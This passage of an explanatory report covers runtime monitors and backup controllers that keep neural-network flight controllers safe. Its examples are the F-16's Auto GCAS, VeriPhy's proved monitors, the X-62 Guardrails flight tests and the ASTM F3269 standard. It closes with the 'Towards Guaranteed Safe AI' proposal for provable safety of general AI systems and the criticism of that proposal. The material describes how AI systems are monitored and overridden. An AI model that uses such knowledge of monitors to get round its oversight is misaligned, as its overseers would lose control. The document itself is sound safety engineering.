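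For a complicated aircraft, engineers may be unable to calculate a large S in advance. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre in every cycle and check that the aircraft would stay within the limits and end in a safe state, such as level circling. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the path of a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn, and his aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

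### When the monitor switches too often

Near the edge of S, control may switch back and forth between the network and the backup, which wears out actuators and makes the motion jerky. A latched monitor avoids this by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition holds, such as the flight path being clear of the ground.

Unnecessary interventions also make pilots trust the system less. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery by Auto GCAS would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Its developers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the developers decided that the system should wait until it was less than 1.5 seconds from the last moment at which it could still clear the ground.

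An overcautious monitor would leave the backup flying most of the time, which defeats the purpose of the network. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that any switching rule depends on how well engineers can describe the states from which the backup can recover. In the toy loop, if the proof covered only states up to 5, the monitor would switch to the backup at 5, although the backup can recover from any state below 10.

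### VeriPhy: a proved monitor in machine code

A monitor protects the aircraft only if its machine code is correct. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) provides a chain of proofs from the equations of motion to the executable monitor.

Prebet and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simplified car that must keep its position p positive, as if there were a wall at zero. The controller sets the velocity v directly and runs at least once every T seconds. A velocity is safe if the car would still be short of the wall after T seconds:

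p + Tv > 0.

If the car is 10 metres from the wall and T is half a second, it may approach at any speed below 20 metres per second. An engineer proves in KeYmaera X that the car never reaches the wall under any controller that respects this condition. A method called ModelPlex derives the monitor's formula from the proved model. VeriPhy then translates the monitor into machine code with CakeML, another verified compiler, and proves that the processor's arithmetic preserves the guarantee. If the real controller chooses a velocity that violates the formula, the monitor substitutes a fallback command.

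The team also worked on the trusted base by building a verified checker for the proofs that KeYmaera X exports, according to the project page, *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*. They tested the monitors on ordinary robot hardware, and a follow-up in 2019 applied the approach to ground robots that drive from point to point.

VeriPhy also generates a monitor for the plant. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that this monitor raises a flag when the measured motion departs from the model in a way that may be unsafe. Bohrer and colleagues conclude that safety then depends only on whether the physical world behaves as modelled, which the program checks as it runs. This improves on a proof whose model is never checked during flight. But the flag doesn't restore the guarantee, because the proof for the fallback relies on the same model.

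### Flight tests and a standard

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report 14 tests of runtime assurance during five flights of the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. Their system, Guardrails, avoids abrupt switching by mixing two commands:

(1 − λ) × the pilot's command + λ × the backup's command.

The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn. The computer continuously simulates this turn and finds the smallest margin h to any limit during it. It then sets λ = e^(−βh), where β is a tuning constant. As the margin shrinks to zero, λ rises from near zero, where the pilot flies normally, to 1, where the backup has full control.

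The test pilot tried to break the limits. The aircraft never crossed the minimum altitude or the virtual fence, but it exceeded its acceleration limits by fractions of a g. The team had limited only the commanded acceleration, because in the model acceleration follows the command with a simple lag and can't overshoot. The real actuators behave in a more complicated way, so this plant assumption failed in flight, though harmlessly. The aircraft also bobbed slightly near the altitude limits, and the system intervened earlier than necessary near the floor. Because the pilot was human, the flights don't show how often Guardrails would have to override a neural network.

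ASTM, a standards organisation, publishes a standard for runtime assurance of unmanned aircraft, F3269, which Hobbs and colleagues describe as the first of its kind. It builds on the Simplex switch and allows several backup controllers, for instance one to avoid other aircraft and one to avoid the ground. A second edition allows other designs. Verification is concentrated on the monitor, the backup and the switching logic, so that developers can use a main controller that can't be certified under current standards. Hobbs and colleagues say a monitor should increase confidence in safety, not replace all confidence in the main controller.

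### What each guarantee covers

| | Monitor and backup | Lyapunov proof about the network |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The aircraft stays in S | The aircraft stays in the region and returns to its target, or close to it |
| After retraining | Still valid | Engineers must repeat the proof |
| Rounding and compiler errors in the network | Cannot make the aircraft leave S | Need a bound on ε and a faithful translation |
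| Safe backup controller | Necessary | Not necessary |
| Correct plant model and sensors | Necessary | Necessary |

The monitor checks the command that the compiled network actually sends, so the safety proof doesn't need a bound on the network's rounding error. The monitor must still allow for errors in its own prediction, and the network must not be able to overwrite the monitor's memory or use up its execution time. A monitor also doesn't ensure that the network controls well. In the toy loop, a network could hold the state at 8.9 forever without triggering the backup.

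Prebet and colleagues used the same condition to monitor a network and to search for faults in it. Their first network learned to drive in a simulator where the car ahead rarely braked hard. In tests where the car ahead braked hard and the network's car had weak brakes, the network's car crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. With the monitor, it crashed in none of 1,000 runs, though this monitor was a Python version without VeriPhy's guarantees about the machine code.

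A smaller network trained with more emergency braking had no crashes in 1,000 test runs. But a verifier found 11,059 regions of states in which the network might choose an unsafe action, and simulations started in those regions produced thousands of crashes. In a few of these simulations, the car crashed even when it braked fully, which the safety proof rules out. These crashes occurred because the simulator calculated the motion in steps that were too coarse.

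The monitor would have prevented the genuine crashes but would not have shown how often the network made mistakes. Using both therefore makes sense for a flight controller, with verification to find and reduce the network's faults and a monitor to catch the rest.

### Proofs for more general AI systems

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose holding much more general AI systems to proofs of this kind. In their scheme, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. In this report's examples, the world model is the plant equations, the safety specification is the level set, and the verifier is α,β-CROWN.

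They argue that tests can't provide strong enough assurance for systems whose failure could be catastrophic. The ACAS Xu collisions support this, since 150 million simulations had missed them. The world model doesn't have to be exact, because it can include uncertainty, as a plant model can include gusts. The proof can then put an upper bound on the probability of harm.

Critics doubt that anyone can write the world model and the specification precisely enough. A flight controller's state is a dozen or so numbers, physics supplies the equations, and safety can mean staying 500 feet apart. Even then, Bak and Tran had to assume that the intruder flies straight. Nobody has comparable equations for how people act on advice or how a society responds to a new technology, and no formula separates harmful effects from harmless ones. Adding uncertainty to the model helps only up to a point. In the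 toy loop, a wider range of growth rates shrinks the region that anyone can prove safe, and a model loose enough to cover human behaviour might leave no such region at all.

Supporters can reply that the proofs should start with narrow tasks, such as an AI system that designs controllers for aircraft or power grids. This is convincing, because engineers already have usable models and specifications for such tasks. The objection still applies to a general assistant that talks to millions of people. A runtime monitor could detect some errors in the world model, but it also needs a safe fallback action. The F-16 could turn away in level flight, but an assistant can't take back dangerous instructions it has already given someone.
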